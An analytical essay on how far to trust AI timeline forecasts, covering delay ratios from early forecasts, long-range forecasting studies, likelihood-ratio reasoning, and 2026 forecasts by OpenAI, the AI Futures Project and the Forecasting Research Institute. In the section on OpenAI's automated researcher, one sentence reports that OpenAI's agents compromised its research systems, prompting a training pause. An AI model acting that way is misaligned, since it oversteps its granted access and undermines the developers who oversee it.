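Suppose, as an illustration, that a company says at the end of 2026 that a machine will be able to do any office job within five years. Turing's forecast took 1.5 times as long as he allowed, and Simon's chess forecast took 4 times as long. Applying those ratios gives

5 × 1.5 = 7.5 years

5 × 4 = 20 years

so the machine would arrive in the middle of 2034 or at the end of 2046.

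Neither date deserves much trust, partly because the forecasts people remember are not typical. People remember Simon's chess forecast because it was bold and failed. Hardly anyone quotes Samuel's forecast that computers would take over accounting, which largely came true.

Collections of recent forecasts have the same problem. Despite its title, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers only eleven forecasts, which the website chose as the "loudest". By September 2026 it had settled five and marked one as true, a success rate of 20 percent. It listed three of the other six as on track, and if those three come true and nothing else changes, the rate will rise to four out of eight. Five cases are also too few to show much, since forecasters who are right half the time would get at most one of five right about 19 percent of the time.

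Leaving out the unresolved forecasts also lowers the median ratio. The median is 2.9 for the five early AI forecasts that came true. With the five unresolved ones included, it is at least 3.1 and has no upper limit, because some of those events may never happen.

The ten forecasts also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Simon made four of them and Good made two. The chess and theorem forecasts come from the same speech and rest on the same premise about heuristic search, so their similar ratios (4 and 3.9) don't independently confirm each other.

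The record doesn't show that delays grow in proportion to the horizon. The five forecasts that came true were 11 to 38 years late, and Turing's, which had the longest horizon, was not the most delayed. If the error is typically a number of years rather than a multiple of the horizon, the five-year forecast would take 16 to 43 years to come true.

The largest difficulty is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out. Someone who wants a late or early date can find a past forecast to justify it. Using Samuel's hardware forecast would leave the five years unchanged, while using the 2016 forecast about theorems, with its ratio of 0.24, would cut them to about 14 months.

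A forecaster's own recent record is a better reference class, and the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has used its own. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that if progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than happening over the course of 2027. By August, AI Futures Project researchers thought the pace was nearer 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028.

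Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. This measure is narrower than the overall pace, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. But anyone who adjusted the scenario's timeline to match each finding would have lengthened it in August and shortened it in November.

### Muehlhauser's study of long-range forecasting

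Because there are so few cases in AI, Muehlhauser looked for more in other fields. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he asked how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead have been, but he could learn very little from past forecasting exercises.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. Grading a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have a million people by 2000 requires deciding where each city ends.

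Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and often nobody had planned to check their accuracy, so they had little reason to be careful. The studies also didn't compare the forecasts with the results of a simple method. For example, Samuel correctly predicted computer speed, but if extending the 1950s trend would have given the same answer, his forecast showed no special skill.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study, which aimed for at least 400 long-range forecasts, but it had a problem that also affects delay ratios. The graders treated every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that NASA-style deep-space stations would have in 1985. The graders marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Delay ratios depend on the same assumption, which suits a forecast that a computer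 will become chess champion but not one about what most psychologists will believe in a given year.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults in his study of political and economic forecasts. He chose precise questions, collected probabilities, and could compare the answers with random guessing. People often cite his remark that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser re-examined the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected.

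| Forecasters | Horizon | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 to 2 years | About 15 points | About 16% |
| Experts | Mostly 3 to 5 years | About 16 points | About 13% |
| Non-experts | Mostly 3 to 5 years | About 14 points | About 13% |

Experts did slightly worse at the longer horizon, where they had no advantage over non-experts. That is mildly discouraging for a five-year forecast about AI, but it is almost no evidence about a 25-year one, because only a few of Tetlock's ten-year forecasts, and none of his 25-year ones, had come due when he published in 2005. Forecasters predicting which party will win an election can also draw on a long history of elections, but they have no past case of a machine reaching human level.

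### How much an announcement should change a probability

Multiplying the predicted wait by some factor assumes that the event will happen, but later than forecast. Another method is to ask how much the forecast should change someone's existing opinion.

As a second illustration, take a person who gives human-level AI a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years. Experts then announce that it is imminent. Suppose they would make this announcement 80 percent of the time if it were true and 40 percent of the time if it were false. In 100 such situations, the results would be:

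| | AI arrives within five years | AI does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Experts announce it | 16 | 32 |
| Experts do not announce it | 4 | 48 |

The experts make 48 announcements, and AI arrives after 16 of them, so the chance rises from 20 to 33 percent. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 80 ÷ 40, or 2, and it multiplies the odds:

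odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 2 = 1/2

Odds of one to two are the same as a 33 percent chance.

Now suppose the experts announce that AI is imminent 80 percent of the time whether or not it is true. They make 16 correct announcements and 64 false ones, so the chance that an announcement is correct is 16 out of 80, or 20 percent, the same as the person's starting estimate. A poor record can therefore remove a forecast's weight, but it doesn't make the forecast evidence of the opposite. An announcement would lower the chance only if experts made it *more* often when it was false. If they made it 40 percent of the time when it was true and 80 percent when it was false, the chance would fall to 11 percent, but it is hard to see why experts would behave like that.

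A lack of announcements is also evidence, because in the table AI arrives in only 4 of the 52 cases (about 8 percent) where experts make none. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses this reasoning to give some weight to researchers at AI companies who expect automated research soon. If nobody at those companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be at least weak evidence in favour.

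The early record can supply only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio: how often experts predicted that human-level AI was near when it was not. In Michie's survey, for example, 27 percent of respondents expected it within twenty years and were wrong. Nobody knows how often experts would predict it when it was near, because that situation has either never occurred or is occurring now.

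Several forecasts that agree may add little to the evidence from one if they share a source. If two experts reached their views independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would raise the chance from 20 to 50 percent. If both had relied on the same report, the second would add very little. In November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their dates forward within days of one another, largely in response to a single study of Anthropic by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

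### The case for lowering confidence

Muehlhauser began his history of AI forecasts with a view he had often encountered, that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic too. In the second illustration, this is the claim that experts say "soon" regardless of the evidence.

This view has some merit. Researchers still work on AI because they expect it to succeed, and companies still need investors. People can also still make the mistake that Dreyfus compared to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. A 1982 Fortune article, quoted by Muehlhauser, called this the "first-step fallacy". Patrick Winston of MIT told the magazine that researchers had once exaggerated more and more to get funding, and he worried that a new fad would end in disappointment.

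Experts have not always predicted that human-level AI would come soon. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few of them discussed it as something to expect in the medium term. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems for narrow commercial tasks. In 1984, near its height, senior researchers held a panel to warn their colleagues against high expectations and introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. If experts made few such forecasts for decades and then began making them, something must have prompted the change.

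Researchers who had seen Simon's and Minsky's forecasts fail had good reason to avoid making their own, so they may have stayed quiet out of embarrassment rather than because of the evidence. They might have done so even if progress had been fast. Their silence therefore weakens the claim that experts always announce success, but it doesn't show that they announce it at the right time.

### Replies from recent experience

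Some people answer that today's forecasters are different from the founders. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes a 2015 conference he attended, where most conversations were about the dangers of AI. Then a journalist, he wrote an article criticizing the attendees for worrying about a technology that did not exist. He now thinks he was plainly wrong. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, banks, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would have been preparing for it.

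Matthews now trusts this group's judgement much more, and he cites some of its forecasts for specific dates. In 2024, for example, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, the total was heading for $650 to $700 billion. Matthews still doubts the group's more extreme claims, such as economic growth of 30 percent a year, and he mentions the Extropians, earlier futurists whose forecasts did badly.

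His evidence has its own selection effect. The people he names from 2015 became prominent because AI became important, and he would have had less reason to remember them otherwise. He also works for the grantmaker once called Open Philanthropy, which funded much of this community. But he is admitting his own public error, which makes his testimony more credible than praise from a long-standing supporter.

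Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public expected far too little progress over the previous eighteen months, and that AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much. When they said something would happen in six months, it generally took six to eighteen, a delay ratio of 1 to 3. Company leaders resemble Simon more than any other group does, because they forecast the success of their own programs, so the reply about different forecasters is least convincing when applied to them.

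A second reply is that forecasters now have measured trends, while Simon had only a few programs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described a simple example. "Coding uplift" is the number of times faster that programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's central guess was that uplift stood at 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers when uplift reached 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings:

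log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

That gives about May 2028. The calculation is much more explicit than anything Simon offered. The trend may be well measured, but the date depends heavily on the starting value, which is disputed. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4, on average, which gives the autumn of 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, which comes from a METR experiment, gives the spring of 2030. METR thought its experiment understated the benefit, and Kokotajlo thinks Anthropic's staff probably overstate it.

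In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to the measurements themselves. METR's best-known chart tracks the length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Naam argues that these tasks are tidier than real work because a computer must be able to mark them right or wrong. He compares the chart with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart's trend implied.

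This is the most serious objection to the reply about trends, because it describes a modern form of Simon's error. The Logic Theorist worked on problems with exact rules, and most management problems had none. However, Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, while METR's report of rapid acceleration is about Anthropic. Naam and METR may be describing companies progressing at different speeds.

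The third reply is that recent mistakes have mostly been underestimates. Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores have also underestimated its progress in mathematics and AI companies' revenue. According to Todd, more than a thousand researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type problem. OpenAI claimed in 2026 that its AI had solved one, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

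But most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. A forecast of human-level AI covers all kinds of work, and errors about mathematics don't show whether forecasts about office jobs will be too slow or too fast. Todd's own mistake is also a reason not to simply add speed to every forecast. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable but made his forecasts too slow, and someone who now assumes constant acceleration could be wrong by as much in the other direction.

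Over-optimism in the 1960s is therefore a weak reason to expect over-optimism today, but a better reason to distrust narrow ranges. In 1959, Good gave a range of 13 to 30 years for a machine that still had not been built 67 years later.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

Several important forecasts were unresolved in late 2026, and their definitions and conditions differ a good deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) repeats the company's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project expects one in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey in which the median expert gave 2050 as the year for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

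| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI may slow down or stop for safety |
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces a company's best human researchers | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
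| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (median) | AGI arrives before 2100 |

When OpenAI announced its target in October 2025, The Decoder described a "fully autonomous AI researcher" that could run independent projects, and *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described an AI that could handle entire research projects. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote of a researcher that "can work under human supervision", while Fortune (2026) still took the target to mean a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI's criteria may have begun to loosen 18 months before the target date, whereas Simon loosened his decades after the event.

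OpenAI gives no probability of meeting its target, and a target differs from a forecast because managers may set ambitious targets to motivate their staff. The company could also miss the date for reasons unrelated to ability. It says it will slow or stop development that it can't make safe, and in the summer of 2026 it paused some training after its agents compromised its research systems.

The forecast looked 29 months ahead. A delay ratio of 1.5 would move the date to the middle of 2029, and a ratio of 4 would move it to the middle of 2035. Todd's range for company leaders, 1 to 3, would give a date between March 2028 and January 2033. His range comes from a closer reference class, but he worked it out for claims about the next six months.

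OpenAI had also promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had met this goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI judged the result by its own measurements. In over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, but it is still far from a researcher that needs no human direction. Agents also did very little high-level planning, the part of the work that most separates a researcher from an intern.

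It would help if OpenAI named outside judges now and had them decide in March 2028 whether the system had chosen and completed several original projects on its own. Muehlhauser doesn't recommend a particular scheme, but he notes that a panel of judges can make almost any vague forecast precise, at a cost.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project publishes probabilities, definitions and frequent revisions, so its forecasts are much easier to assess than Simon's. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define the arrival of an automated coder as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

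In November the group turned to a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues all expect this in 2027. Lifland's own median had been about 2030.

The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model used by Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4 percent. An outcome that unlikely is reason to suspect the model as well as bad luck. Lifland and colleagues do suspect it, but they could not establish what had gone wrong. They still took some of their new dates from that model,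 using only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

The estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks the group moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

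Both definitions depend on what a company *would* prefer, which nobody can observe directly, and no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to test a forecast. The forecast is also conditional, so it will lapse without being right or wrong if governments or companies deliberately slow down in 2027.

### The median of 2050

The date of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) comes from a survey in the spring of 2026, and people often quote it without its condition. The experts gave a median chance of 80 percent that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The 2050 date applies only if it does. Combining the two medians gives a rough overall figure:

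0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

By this calculation, the experts gave AGI about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and would put even odds at a later date. Superforecasters put even odds at 2047, under the same condition.

Multiplying the 24-year horizon by 4 would put AGI in 2122, which the condition rules out. A later date would also be the wrong correction for this group, because FRI's experts have recently underestimated progress on tests. The closest early case is Michie's survey, which also polled people who were mostly not famous, and its median answer has not yet turned out badly wrong.

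FRI's experts and the AI Futures Project clearly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Wording can move such a forecast by decades, as the questions about tasks and occupations did in the 2024 survey that Portfolio reports, but different definitions do not explain this gap. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, and that is a higher standard than FRI's, which is beating nine in ten professionals. A deliberate slowdown is also unlikely to account for a gap of more than twenty years. FRI's survey came before METR's report, which may explain part of the difference.

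The end of 2027 will provide some evidence about who is right. Suppose the AI Futures Project gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60 percent chance of arriving that year and a sceptic gives it 10 percent. If it arrives, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 10, or 6, in the group's favour. If it doesn't, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI development, the ratio is 90 ÷ 40, or 2.25, in the sceptic's favour. A success should therefore raise confidence in the group by much more than a miss should lower it.
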